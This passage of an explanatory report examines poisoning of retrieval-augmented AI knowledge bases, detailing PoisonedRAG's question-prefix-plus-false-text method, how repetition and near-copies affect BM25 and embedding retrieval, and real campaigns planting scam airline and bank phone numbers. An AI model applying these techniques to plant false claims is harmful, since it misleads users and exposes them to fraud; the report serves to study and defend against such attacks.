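# Repeated sentences and false citations in the poisoning of AI knowledge bases

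## What is knowledge-base poisoning, and has it happened outside experiments?

Knowledge-base poisoning is the planting of false text in a knowledge base, the store of documents that an AI system searches before it answers a question. The systems at risk use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from passages fetched from that store. The knowledge base may hold a hospital's records, a company's manuals or a copy of Wikipedia, and for AI search products it is in effect the open web. Developers use RAG because a language model's training data stops at some date and covers specialised subjects thinly, and the model tends to give plausible wrong answers to questions outside that data. Fetching passages helps with these problems, but it also gives anyone who can write to the knowledge base some influence over the answers.

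Someone with that access can state a false claim once, repeat it until it fills the search results, or cite works that do not exist to make it look well sourced. How much repetition or false citations add to the claim's effect depends on how the system retrieves passages from the knowledge base and uses them in an answer.

### From question to answer

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced this attack on RAG systems. Its running example, the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", illustrates the attack's steps.

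The work begins before anyone asks. Software cuts each document into chunks, stretches of text that the system indexes and retrieves as one unit. An encoder (itself a neural network) turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts on similar matters lie close together. A database stores the embeddings. When the question arrives, the system makes an embedding of it too, with the same encoder or with a partner trained alongside it, and compares the question with every chunk. In symbols, the similarity score of a chunk T for a question Q is

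S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and for chunks. Sim is commonly the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) or the cosine, which is the same sum after scaling both lists to length one. The retriever, the search component, keeps the k highest-scoring chunks. These are the top-k; Zou and colleagues mostly set k to five. The system then joins those chunks to the question, and the language model writes its answer from the combined text and from whatever it learned in training. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, split the same process into eight steps, but the order is the one just given.

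The score measures how close a chunk is to the question, not whether the chunk is true or who wrote it. The system retrieves only a small, fixed number of chunks, k, so each planted chunk it retrieves displaces a clean one.

The formula above describes laboratory systems much better than it describes commercial AI search tools such as Google's AI Overviews. These machine-written summaries, which appear above Google's search results, draw on a full web search engine with its own ranking signals.

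### What the attacker can do

The threat model for knowledge-base poisoning (the assumptions about what an attacker wants and can do) is that the attacker can add text to the store but cannot change the model or the search software. In Zou and colleagues' version, the attacker picks a target question and a wrong answer, such as that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and then adds a few texts. The attacker cannot read the rest of the knowledge base or query the language model. In the harder, black-box setting, the attacker cannot query the retriever either. In the easier, white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when a system uses a publicly available retriever.

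Papers define these labels differently. Arzanipour and colleagues' black-box attacker can query the system and see its answers, which is more access than Zou and colleagues allow. Arzanipour and colleagues also classify attackers by how much they know about the stored documents or the training data. This gives four types, ranging from an attacker with an ordinary user's view of the system to one who can see inside the model and knows some or all of the data.

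Attackers can often add text to a knowledge base easily. Anyone can put up a web page, and an employee can add a file to an internal store. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

Unlike poisoning training data, poisoning a knowledge base leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and removing the planted text removes its influence on later retrievals. It also differs from prompt injection, in which planted text contains an instruction for the model to obey. From here on, a "poisoned chunk" is one that only makes a false statement. Such a chunk is harder to spot than an instruction, because a false statement about who runs a company has the same form as a true one.

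### The two conditions

To work, a planted chunk must get into the top-k for the target question, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition, and must then lead the model to the attacker's answer, which they call the generation condition. Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. For example, the text most similar to a question is the question itself, but a chunk that contains only the question has no answer for the model to use.

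They solved this by splitting the chunk into two halves. The first half, a question prefix, copies the target question word for word so that the chunk gets a high similarity score. The second half is a false text of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that supports the wrong answer. In the white-box version, an optimisation procedure alters the first half to raise the score further, though this made little difference to the results.

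The main experiment used three public question-answering collections: Natural Questions (about 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia), HotpotQA (about 5.2 million, also from Wikipedia) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million from the web). For each collection, the team chose 100 questions with short factual answers and planted five poisoned texts per question. In the black-box attack, the system using Google's PaLM 2 as its language model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Across all eight models tested, this attack success rate ranged from 88% to 99%.

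The comparison attacks explain the result better than the headline finding does. Each also planted five texts per question, but most met only one of the conditions.

| Planted text | Natural Questions: share of top five / attack success | HotpotQA: share of top five / attack success | MS-MARCO: share of top five / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% / 3% | 100% / 6% | 100% / 2% |
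| Random characters tuned to the retriever | 99% / 1% | 100% / 1% | 97% / 3% |
| The false text alone | 48% / 69% | 99% / 100% | 36% / 57% |
| Question prefix plus false text | 96% / 97% | 100% / 99% | 89% / 91% |

The retriever picks the chunks in the first two rows nearly every time, but they almost never change the answer in the intended direction. The third row shows the false text without its prefix. On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, this text filled fewer than half of the places, and adding the question as a prefix raised both retrieval and success considerably. On HotpotQA, the false text alone filled 99% of the places and succeeded every time. Copying the question therefore helps on some collections but is not always necessary.

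Zou and colleagues' 97% success rate includes every output that contained the target answer, which could include answers that mention the false claim only to reject it. When they checked the Natural Questions results by hand, GPT-4's rate fell modestly, from 97% to 92%. Without any attack, the default system answered only 70% of the target questions from Natural Questions correctly, so it was not especially strong. The tests also used older models such as PaLM 2 and GPT-4, so the 2024 figures are only a starting point for estimating the rate for the systems of 2026.

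The number of planted texts relative to the number retrieved matters more than any of these. The attacker planted five texts, and the retriever returned five. When the attack worked as designed, the model received almost no clean text, so its agreement with the planted claim shows little about how it would respond if a true passage appeared beside that claim.

### Three meanings of duplication

What happened there can be called retrieval flooding, meaning that poisoned text takes most or all of the top-k places. Papers also use broader terms, such as "knowledge corruption" and "corpus poisoning", for the attack as a whole. People sometimes loosely call flooding "duplication", a word that covers three different things.

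Within-chunk repetition means that the same sentence or phrase occurs several times in one chunk. The repetition changes the chunk's embedding and perhaps its score, but the chunk can still fill only one place in the results.

Near-copies are separate chunks that have the same meaning and the same or almost the same wording. Similar texts have similar embeddings, so near-copies tend to get similar scores. If one gets into the top-k, the rest are likely to as well, so this is the form of duplication that can crowd out clean passages.

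Copying the user's question is a different kind of repetition, because the copied text resembles a query that a user has not yet typed. A single chunk that begins with such a question repeats nothing within itself and may not resemble any other chunk in the store.

PoisonedRAG plants five false texts for each claim and starts each text with the target question. It does not rely on repetition within a single text. The five texts come from separate runs of GPT-4 and differ in wording, so whether they count as near-copies depends on how strict the comparison is. That strictness also determines what the paper's duplicate-filter test can catch.

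### Cases on the open web

The evidence of poisoning outside experiments comes from journalists, search consultants and security companies. All of it concerns AI products that search the web, where people add text to the knowledge base by publishing a page.

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, described the best-known case. He had published a single article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, citing an invented contest in South Dakota and putting himself first. The article took him 20 minutes to write, according to a passage quoted in CleanTechnica's *Hacking AI in Simple Ways to Spread Misinformation* (2026). He said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours, although his site gets little traffic.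 Anthropic's Claude did not present the ranking as fact.

The obscurity of the subject helped him. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that Google's data on searches for the topic show a flat line, and Google blamed "data voids", subjects on which the web holds hardly anything. Under top-k retrieval, if nothing else in the store concerns the question, a single false page has no competition for first place, so the attacker doesn't need copies.

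Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published a rival article that ranked her first, but the AI product she tried kept naming Germain. In an interview, Germain guessed that this was mainly because other pages had by then repeated his claim, including several blog posts and his own BBC article, which said the claim was false. This is the episode's best evidence about the effect of repetition, but it is weak. His page was also older than hers, and an article on the BBC's site may carry weight regardless of how many other pages repeat the claim.

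A case from 2025 shows more clearly how sites copy from one another. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), Lily Ray, the search consultant who had tipped Germain off, recounts asking the AI search service Perplexity for industry news. It described a "September 2025 Perspective Core Algorithm Update" at Google that had never happened. Perplexity cited two marketing agencies' blogs with machine-written articles, and the story had spread to several other sites. Months later ChatGPT and Google's AI products still described what the update had changed, though on further questioning a model's answers would seem to acknowledge that it wasn't real. The false story may have spread without anyone planning it. Ray's working theory is that one AI-written article invented a detail, automated sites copied it, and the copies then served as citations for one another. She argues that AI search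 treats repetition as consensus.

Ray's own experiment does not fit that last step well. In January 2026 she published a blog article about another Google update that had not happened, saying that Google approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours AI Overviews were repeating the story, including the pizza detail, while hers was the only site making the claim. ChatGPT repeated it too, but noted that it did not match Google's formal announcements. Ray wondered whether her site's standing among search professionals had helped, but Germain's result with a little-read site suggests that such standing was not necessary. Neither test started with copies on other sites, though feeds and scrapers later began to spread Ray's article, and she then deleted it.

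Poisoning is more serious when it is used for fraud. In December 2025 the security company Aurascape announced what it believed to be the first real campaign of this kind. Attackers had planted scam telephone numbers for airlines across the web, including on compromised government and university sites, so that AI assistants would give them out as official. In several of Aurascape's tests, the assistant gave the correct number even though it had drawn context from pages that contained scam numbers, so the poisoned text met the retrieval condition but not the generation condition. These findings come from a vendor's press release, and its claim that such pages will sooner or later affect the answers is a prediction.

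A larger campaign, reported as "Dark Sourcery", came to light in September 2026. Three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, found active attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* of 28 September. Thousands of new posts appear each day on government and university sites and on social networks, and AI systems can still access cached copies after a site removes the original. The false phone numbers contain emojis and unusual characters that AI systems still read as digits, so a filter that searches for one exact string would miss many of them. Callers reach a professional-sounding call centre that charges far more than the official rates.

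The campaign deliberately repeats the same false contact details in many places to give them weight, according to Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, a Serbian report on the research that puts the number of pages in the tens of thousands. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* reports that the researchers' company, Vigilance Security, says the manipulation becomes more effective when it combines different kinds of source, including respected institutional sites, forums and reviews. If so, the campaign's success would depend on the variety and reputation of its sources as much as on the number of pages. The Italian report adds that the count of 374 affected companies is Vigilance Security's own and that the full extent of the campaign is unknown. The number of victims is also unknown.

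None of these cases shows that repetition itself caused a false answer. Testing that would require posting the same claim once in one trial and many times in another, on comparable sites with comparable competing pages, and then comparing the answers. The hot-dog page and Ray's pizza story show that a single page can be enough when no other pages cover the topic. Airlines and banks publish their own support numbers, so scammers have to compete with those pages and plausibly need many posts to succeed. Globes does not report how often an assistant returned a false support number, or how that varied with the number of posts.

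### Google's response

The companies have not treated all of this as a security matter. Google told the Dark Sourcery researchers that its vulnerability reward programme did not cover misleading AI output. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible", saying that a model's responses vary from one query to the next.

Google has dealt with the problem as spam instead. On 15 May 2026 Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reported a change to the opening of the company's spam policies. The definition of spam previously covered content made to deceive users or to rank highly, and it now adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* presents this as a clarification of existing rules. The rest of the policy supports that reading, since it already prohibited practices similar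 to two of the forms of duplication described above. The rule on keyword stuffing covers repeating a phrase until it sounds unnatural. The rules on scraping and "scaled content abuse" cover republishing other sites' text with small changes and generating many pages of unoriginal material to influence rankings. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from results.

Whether a policy of this kind applies depends on purpose and technique, and those duplication rules don't cover a false claim published once on a personal website. Such a policy is also hard to enforce, for reasons given in a Cornell Tech paper that Southern (2026) discusses in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*.

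One sign of change concerns a milder form of manipulation, the "best of" list in which a company ranks itself first. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, by Ray's count, AI Overviews' citations of such lists fell by 38%. The fall alone does not show that the policy caused it. Rijo also reports that 83% of the AI answers that use these pages leave out the brand that wrote them, so the company usually gains nothing when its page is retrieved.

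## Does repeating a sentence make a chunk easier to retrieve?

Repeating a relevant sentence can make a chunk easier to retrieve, mainly when the rest of the chunk has little to do with the question. The extra copies then make up more of the chunk and raise its score. Repetition helps much less when the chunk is short and already on the subject. The size of the effect depends on how the search system scores text, and it is easier to work out for keyword search, the older of the two common methods.

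### Keyword search

Website owners manipulated early search engines by stuffing pages with search terms. BM25, the standard formula for keyword search, limits what they can gain that way. It counts how often each word of the question occurs in a chunk and ignores the order of the words. Each question word adds to the chunk's score a weight for its rarity in the store, multiplied by

f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L/A)),

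where f is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, L is the chunk's length in words and A is the average length across the store. The setting k₁ controls how quickly further occurrences stop counting, and b controls how heavily length counts against a chunk. *Understanding Scanned Receipts* (2020), which searched with the widely used Lucene software, set k₁ to 1.2 and b to 0.75. With those values the formula gives the following results for one question word.

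| Copies | Word repeated, chunk stays at average length | Whole average-length passage repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 1.77 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 1.14 |
| Upper limit | 2.20 | 1.16 |

In the middle column, extra occurrences of the word replace other words, so the chunk does not grow, but five occurrences still score less than twice as much as one. In the last column, the whole passage is repeated, and the length penalty cancels most of the gain. Repeating a text in full multiplies f and L by the same number, so the only benefit comes from the part of the denominator that does not depend on length, k₁ × (1 − b) = 0.3. Under these settings, full repetition can never raise a text's score by more than 30%, whatever its original length. It would add nothing if b were 1, while five copies would score 1.77 if b were 0, because there would be no length penalty.

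Repeating a sentence also raises a chunk's BM25 score only through the question words the sentence contains. The words that state the false answer are usually not in the question, so BM25 counts extra copies of them only as added length.

These figures illustrate the general pattern more than the behavior of any particular product, because the formula has many variants, as *BM25S* (2024) points out. A system that cuts documents into fixed-size chunks may also spread a much-repeated passage over several of them. The result is several nearly identical chunks rather than one chunk with more repetition, which affects the search results differently.

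### Embeddings as averages

Dense retrievers compare embeddings rather than counting words. The encoder gives each token (a word or piece of a word) its own vector, and many retrievers average those vectors to get one embedding for the chunk. If each sentence contributed to the average independently of its neighbours, the effect of repetition would be easy to calculate.

Suppose a sentence has a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the question. It shares a chunk with four filler sentences of the same length, each with a similarity of 0.30 to the question and 0.40 to the sentence. To keep the sum short, let the four fillers have identical embeddings, and scale every sentence's embedding to length one. With n copies of the sentence, the chunk scores

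(0.80n + 1.20) / √(n² + 3.2n + 16).

The numerator adds up the similarities to the question, 0.80 for each copy and 4 × 0.30 for the filler. The denominator is the length of the combined vector, because cosine similarity divides by length. One copy of the sentence gives a score of about 0.45, four copies give 0.66 and sixteen give 0.78. The first three extra copies add 0.21, and the next twelve add only 0.12.

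Repeating the sentence moves the chunk's embedding closer to the sentence's embedding, so in this example the chunk's score approaches 0.80 but never exceeds it. A chunk that contains one copy of the sentence and nothing else scores 0.80, so deleting the filler raises the score more than adding any number of copies.

If the fillers differ from one another, with a mutual similarity of 0.40, they partly cancel out and the three scores become 0.55, 0.72 and 0.79. Under cosine scoring, a chunk can sometimes score slightly higher than its best sentence if the filler covers part of the question that the sentence misses. Further copies of the sentence reduce this gain and bring the score back towards 0.80.

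### Where the averaging picture fails

The assumption that sentences contribute independently does not hold for real encoders. The network computes each token's vector using the surrounding text, so the second copy of a sentence gets slightly different vectors from the first and also changes the vectors of everything else in the chunk.

Data from Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, allow a check on this. They appended other texts to texts from MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, and measured how far the embeddings moved. One of their retrievers was Contriever, which averages its token vectors. An original text's dot product with itself averaged 2.95, and its dot product with the combined text differed from that by 0.13 or less on average. In one set, the appended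 texts had an average dot product of 0.43 with the originals. Plain averaging of two equally long texts would then have cut the dot product from 2.95 to about 1.7.

So the added text diluted the original much less than expected from the arithmetic, at least under dot-product scoring. Xian and colleagues describe the shift as roughly perpendicular to the original embedding, which leaves the dot product almost unchanged. They also found that Contriever produces longer embedding vectors for longer documents. Cosine similarity divides out that extra vector length, so it would show more dilution than the dot product. MedCPT, a retriever for biomedical text, showed the same perpendicular shift without the growth in vector length.

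This helps to explain why a question prefix keeps working when a false text follows it. Xian and colleagues planted chunks made of a medical question followed by text on some other matter, and these reached the top two results in 58% to 100% of cases, depending on the retriever, the store and the question set. A planted chunk could outrank the clean passages without much repetition because the clean passages were not very similar to the question either. Contriever's embeddings of the clean passages it retrieved were at about 70 degrees to the question, a cosine similarity of about 0.34.

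Many retrievers put a special marker at the start of the text and use that marker's vector as the embedding of the whole text, instead of averaging. One example is bge-m3, the encoder in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026). The network learns during training what to collect in that vector, so a sentence that fills half the chunk does not necessarily have half the influence. Input length is also limited, to 8,192 tokens in that paper's set-up, and an encoder that cuts off text at its limit ignores any copies of the sentence beyond it.

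### Repeated names

In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested how retrievers respond when a document repeatedly names the subject of the question. They started with Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia texts in which annotators marked each fact's subject, relation and answer. They used a template to turn each fact into a question, such as "Where was James Paul Maher born?"

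The test uses two short documents for each of 250 questions, both opening with the sentence that gives the answer. In the example about Maher, the next two sentences of one document name him again, while those of the other come from the same article but do not name him. None of the added sentences contains the answer, so a retriever that looked only for the answer would score both documents equally.

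The team ran this comparison on six dense retrievers. Two were versions of Contriever, and the other four (two Dragon models, COCO-DR and RetroMAE) take their embedding from the marker at the start of the text. The retrievers favoured the documents with more mentions. The evidence is a paired t-statistic, the average difference in score divided by its standard error. It shows that the preference was consistent across questions, but not how many places the extra mentions would raise a document in a real search.

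A second analysis grouped documents by their length and by how often they named the subject. Scores rose with the number of mentions and fell with length. A repeated sentence adds both mentions and length, so it could raise or lower the score overall.

Length seems to matter more than repetition. The retrievers strongly preferred the answer sentence alone to the same sentence followed by the rest of its article. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute this to a "pollution effect", in which unrelated text dilutes the useful part of the embedding. They reviewed 60 retrieval failures by hand and marked long documents as a problem in 33 and repetition in only 6. This agrees with the averaging example, where removing filler helped more than adding copies.

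One of the paper's tests combined several of these preferences. A foil document gave the subject's name twice and then one sentence about the subject, without the answer. The other document contained the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. The test covered eight retrieval models, including ColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for every token, and the much larger ReasonIR-8B. They scored the document with the answer higher in at most 8% of cases. When the team added a sentence with a wrong answer to the foil, five of the six original retrievers scored it higher every time, and Contriever did so in 98.8% of cases. GPT-4o models answered less accurately with that poisoned document than with no document.

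Those figures are weak evidence about repetition alone, because the foil was also much shorter than the competing passage and had the subject's name first, and each of these raises scores independently. The test also exaggerates how poorly clean passages would usually score, since in a normal knowledge base their one useful sentence is rarely surrounded by sentences on an unrelated subject.

### Repeated questions and keywords

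Score differences don't show whether repetition would move a passage into the top results. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested this with DL19 and DL20, two sets of search questions that researchers use with the MS-MARCO web passages. They took random passages from the collection and inserted either the whole question or just its keywords at the start, one, two or three times. In a separate test, they inserted random off-topic sentences into a passage that the model already ranked highly.

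Five dense retrievers then ranked the altered passage against the full collection. Four rerankers, slower models that reorder a shortlist, ranked it among 100 passages selected by BM25. The table gives the share of trials in which the altered passage reached the top five.

| System | Question in random passage: 1 / 2 / 3 copies | Keywords in random passage: 1 / 2 / 3 copies | Off-topic text in relevant passage: 1 / 2 insertions |
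|---|---|---|---|
| **Retrievers** | | | |
| BGE-base | 1.6% / 28.5% / 42.9% | 1.0% / 9.9% / 19.4% | 34.2% / 16.1% |
| BGE-large | 1.4% / 19.6% / 34.0% | 0.6% / 10.3% / 15.1% | 56.3% / 34.6% |
| E5, fine-tuned | 0.0% / 31.3% / 46.8% | 0.4% / 16.7% / 31.8% | 66.4% / 39.2% |
| E5, unsupervised | 18.4% / 28.7% / 37.5% | 5.4% / 10.3% / 13.2% | 33.2% / 21.9% |
| Arctic-base | 4.3% / 34.8% / 42.5% | 2.1% / 15.5% / 24.7% | 56.1% / 32.2% |
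| **Rerankers** | | | |
| MiniLM | 36.9% / 49.1% / 50.9% | 28.0% / 36.1% / 37.9% | 62.5% / 42.9% |
| MonoT5-base | 26.6% / 51.8% / 61.2% | 22.9% / 38.4% / 42.5% | 57.3% / 34.8% |
| MonoT5-large | 25.6% / 48.9% / 57.1% | 16.3% / 28.0% / 31.8% | 42.1% / 29.1% |
| RankT5-base | 8.5% / 34.6% / 42.5% | 6.8% / 27.6% / 34.6% | 74.4% / 55.9% |

This is the clearest evidence that repetition within a passage can change what a search returns. For four of the five retrievers, a random passage almost never reached the top five with one copy of the question, but did so in at least a third of trials with three copies. The second copy generally mattered more than the third. All nine systems were affected, and the larger versions of BGE and MonoT5 were not reliably safer than the smaller ones.

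Averaging explains most of this. MS-MARCO passages average about 58 words, so a six-word question would make up roughly a tenth of such a passage after one insertion and nearly a quarter after three. The surrounding text is irrelevant to the question, so it heavily dilutes a single copy, and extra copies reduce that dilution.

Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG chunks filled most of the top five results with only one copy of the question each. The two experiments used different retrievers and questions, so their results are not directly comparable. But the PoisonedRAG chunks also included a short text on the question's subject, while Tamber and Lin used random passages. How much repetition helps probably depends on the rest of the text in the chunk.

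The last column of the table shows the opposite effect, with a relevant passage's rank falling in all nine systems when it contained more off-topic text. Repetition, then, increases the weight of whatever text it repeats, which helps only if that text resembles the question.

A question or its keywords usually had the most effect at the start of a passage, while off-topic text usually lowered its ranking least at the end. With Arctic-base, a relevant passage stayed in the top five in 56.1% of trials when the off-topic sentence was at the start and 83.9% when it was at the end. One exception was the unsupervised E5 model, which was most susceptible to a question at the end of a random passage (37.3%, against 18.4% at the start).

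Tamber and Lin also asked two language models to judge how relevant the altered passages were. GPT-4o rated passages with repeated questions or keywords highly relevant in at most 1% of cases, but it still gave a high rating to over 90% of relevant passages containing sentences that didn't belong. A language model that screens results might catch crude repetition, but these results give no reason to expect it to detect a false claim in a passage that is otherwise on the subject.

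A trained classifier also did well against the crude forms. Tamber and Lin built two, and across seven datasets the better one missed at most 0.5% of passages with inserted keywords and 2.2% of those with inserted questions. It wrongly flagged between 0.3% and 3.2% of clean passages. However, it was trained on the same kinds of insertion. The other classifier, which differed only in the off-topic sentences used in training, missed more than 10% of passages with inserted questions on two of the datasets.

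### Rewriting the query

Many RAG systems have a language model rewrite the user's question before searching, which could weaken any attack that relies on matching the original question. Xian and colleagues found that this gave little protection. After GPT-4 paraphrased the questions, chunks built on the original wording still reached the top two about 80% of the time or more in most of their tests.

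Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) looked at repetition specifically in *Masking or Mitigating*. They tested six retrievers on the paired documents from *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* and compared a simple rewrite of the question with two more elaborate methods. In HyDE, a language model writes an imaginary passage that answers the question, and the system searches with that passage instead of the question. Query2Doc adds such a passage to the question and searches with both. They also tried each of these with a language model further trained on the article behind each test pair.

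Before rewriting, the average t-statistic, ignoring its sign, was 15.57 for the preference for short documents and 5.17 for the preference for repeated mentions. Simple rewriting lowered the repetition figure to 2.37, while HyDE and Query2Doc barely changed it (4.86 and 4.99).

On that measure, simple rewriting looks like a partial defence, but a second measure contradicts this. Goyal and colleagues also calculated the correlation between retrieval scores and the number of times a document used the query's words. It averaged 0.21 with the original questions, and all five methods increased it. Simple rewriting more than doubled it. They attribute the conflict to rewriting making scores noisier, which lowers the t-statistic even though the underlying preference can remain or grow. They also noticed that language models tend to repeat the question's terms when they write imaginary answers, which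 would favour documents that do the same.

The foil test supports the less favorable interpretation. Simple rewriting left RetroMAE at 0% and Contriever at 0.8%, and raised COCO-DR only from 2.0% to 3.6%. HyDE did better with COCO-DR, at 20%, and reached 26% after the extra training. It is hard to tell what the 26% means for practice, because the model had trained on the same article that the test documents came from. Even with that training, the retriever chose the wrong document about three times in four. The study did not test BM25 or systems that combine it with embeddings, or check whether the final answers improved.

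### From words to whole sentences

None of these experiments repeated a complete false statement inside a chunk. Fayyaz and colleagues repeated a name across different sentences, and Tamber and Lin repeated the question or its keywords. Repeating a false statement should have an effect in the same direction, since a false answer to a question about OpenAI will normally name OpenAI, and repeating the sentence repeats the name. The effect is probably smaller, because copies of the question pull a chunk's embedding towards a perfect match, while copies of a statement pull it towards an embedding that matches the question less closely. The increases in the table are therefore a rough upper limit for repeated statements rather than an estimate.

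Studies that duplicate whole documents come closer to this case, but their results disagree. Information retrieval researchers have long used a set of rules for how a sensible search formula should behave. One rule is that repeating a document's full text should not lower its score. Câmara and Hauff (2022), in *Diagnosing BERT with Retrieval Heuristics*, tested nine such rules on DistilBERT, a compact language model that they had trained to rank web documents. It ranked documents much better than a traditional keyword method but followed none of the nine rules. Breaking the duplication rule means scoring a document lower when its text is repeated. *Toward the Understanding of Deep Text Matching Models for Information Retrieval* (2021) ran the same kind of test on other neural matching models and found that they satisfied the rule well, scoring the doubled document higher.

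Training may explain some of the difference. *ESimCSE* (2021) compared two sentence encoders by repeating the words that a sentence shared with an unrelated query. The average similarity rose by 0.68 for the standard encoder, SimCSE, but by only 0.05 for ESimCSE, which had seen repeated words during training. A defender also can't count on a length penalty to offset the copies, as it does in BM25. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025) reports that two neural retrievers, TAS-B and SPLADEv2, often fail to lower a document's score when it gains words that are not in the query, whereas BM25 almost always lowers it.

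The effect of a repeated sentence therefore needs to be measured on the retriever in use, with the copies replacing filler so that the chunk's length stays constant. On present evidence, a long and mostly irrelevant chunk could gain a good deal from repetition, while a short chunk about the question would probably gain little and might even become harder to retrieve. An attacker who can write such a short chunk has little reason to repeat anything in it, so a detector that counts repeated sentences would miss it.

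## How do near-copies crowd clean passages out of the results?

Near-copies tend to get similar scores, so they can take several of the top k places at once. The clean passages keep their scores and stay in the knowledge base, but they fall out of the top k, so the language model never receives them.

### Counting the places

Suppose an attacker plants m near-copies that all score about the same for a question, and c clean passages score higher. Those clean passages come first and the copies take what remains of the k places, so the number of poisoned places is

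min(m, k − c),

or zero when c is at least k.

When the planted chunks differ in score, the attacker's j-th best chunk enters the top k if it outscores the (k − j + 1)-th best clean passage. With k at five, the attacker's best chunk only has to beat the fifth-best clean passage, which is often weak. To fill all five places, the attacker's fifth-best chunk has to beat the best clean passage.

For five near-copies with equal scores, the count comes out as follows.

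| Clean passages that outscore the copies | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 (100%) | 5 (100%) | 5 (50%) | 5 (25%) |
| One | 2 (67%) | 4 (80%) | 5 (50%) | 5 (25%) |
| Three | 0 (0%) | 2 (40%) | 5 (50%) | 5 (25%) |

A store with little on a subject is close to the top row, because few of its clean passages could outscore the copies. A small k then makes the crowding worse, because the results end before the clean passages that rank below the copies. But if three clean passages outscore the copies, a search that returns only three chunks excludes the copies. The poisoned share peaks when k equals m + c, and a defender doesn't know m or c in advance.

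Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each extra copy in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. They planted one, three or five documents per question in two public search collections, SciFact and NFCorpus, which each hold a few thousand documents. Each planted document was the question followed by a text from a prompt-injection benchmark. The study tested only retrieval, so no language model read the results. The figures below are for SciFact, using a search that combined BM25 with an older embedding method and returned ten documents. The nDCG score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top.

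| Planted documents | Questions with a planted document in the top ten | Questions with a relevant document in the top ten | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 66.3% | 0.465 |
| 1 | 100% | 64.7% | 0.328 |
| 3 | 100% | 59.3% | 0.232 |
| 5 | 100% | 54.7% | 0.183 |

The first planted document always reached the top ten, so the other four could not make the poison any more likely to appear there and only displaced other documents. With five planted, all five were in the top ten on average, but the share of questions with a relevant document there fell by only about 12 percentage points, because the displaced documents had ranked sixth to tenth and most of the relevant ones had ranked higher.

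The larger fall in nDCG is roughly what we would expect if the planted documents usually took the first five places, because nDCG gives a document in sixth place 36% of the credit it gives one in first. In that case, a system that used only the top five documents would have had almost no clean ones.

Poisoned documents written for one question can also take up places in the results for another. Sung and colleagues planted five documents for every SciFact question at once, so that planted text made up 22% of the store. The top ten results then contained an average of 6.34 poisoned documents, of which at least 1.34 on average must have been written for other questions.

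### How many places PoisonedRAG's passages take

Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, counted the places taken by the passages that the PoisonedRAG team released. For each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, they pooled the five planted passages with the five best clean ones and ranked the ten with Contriever, once with the question prefix and once without it.

| Planted passages | Average number in the top five | Questions with all five places poisoned |
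|---|---|---|
| With the question prefix | 4.79 | 86 of 100 |
| Without it | 2.40 | 14 of 100 |

The averages match the 96% and 48% that Zou and colleagues reported for the same collection. The last column is new and shows that the planted passages are spread unevenly across questions. If each of the five places had an independent 48% chance of holding a planted passage, all five would hold one on about 3 questions in 100. Without the prefix, this happened on 14 in 100, so planted passages tend to appear together.

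Near-copies should produce this clustering, though part of it may arise because some questions have much weaker clean passages than others. Either way, the model gets only poisoned passages on some questions, so an average of 2.40 does not mean that it usually gets an even mix.

The prefix brings all five passages closer to the question, so fewer clean passages outscore them. On the 86 questions where no clean passages remained in the top five, even a perfect filter would leave the model with no passages, and it would have to search again or go further down the ranking.

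In a smaller store of 24,295 documents, with a different encoder and ten places in the results, Kumar and Sahaym found that 93% of the poisoned passages still reached the results without their prefix. They expect a lower figure in a store of millions of documents, where more clean passages compete for each question. Tests on small stores therefore probably overstate how often poisoned passages without a prefix would reach the results.

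### Retrievers, depth and extra sources

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, varied several design choices together, running every combination of the following settings, 432 in all:

- two question sets, drawn from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO;
- three retrievers: BM25, a dense retriever called BGE, and one that follows links between related documents in a graph;
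- a k of two, three or five;
- one database, which was poisoned, or two databases with one or both poisoned;
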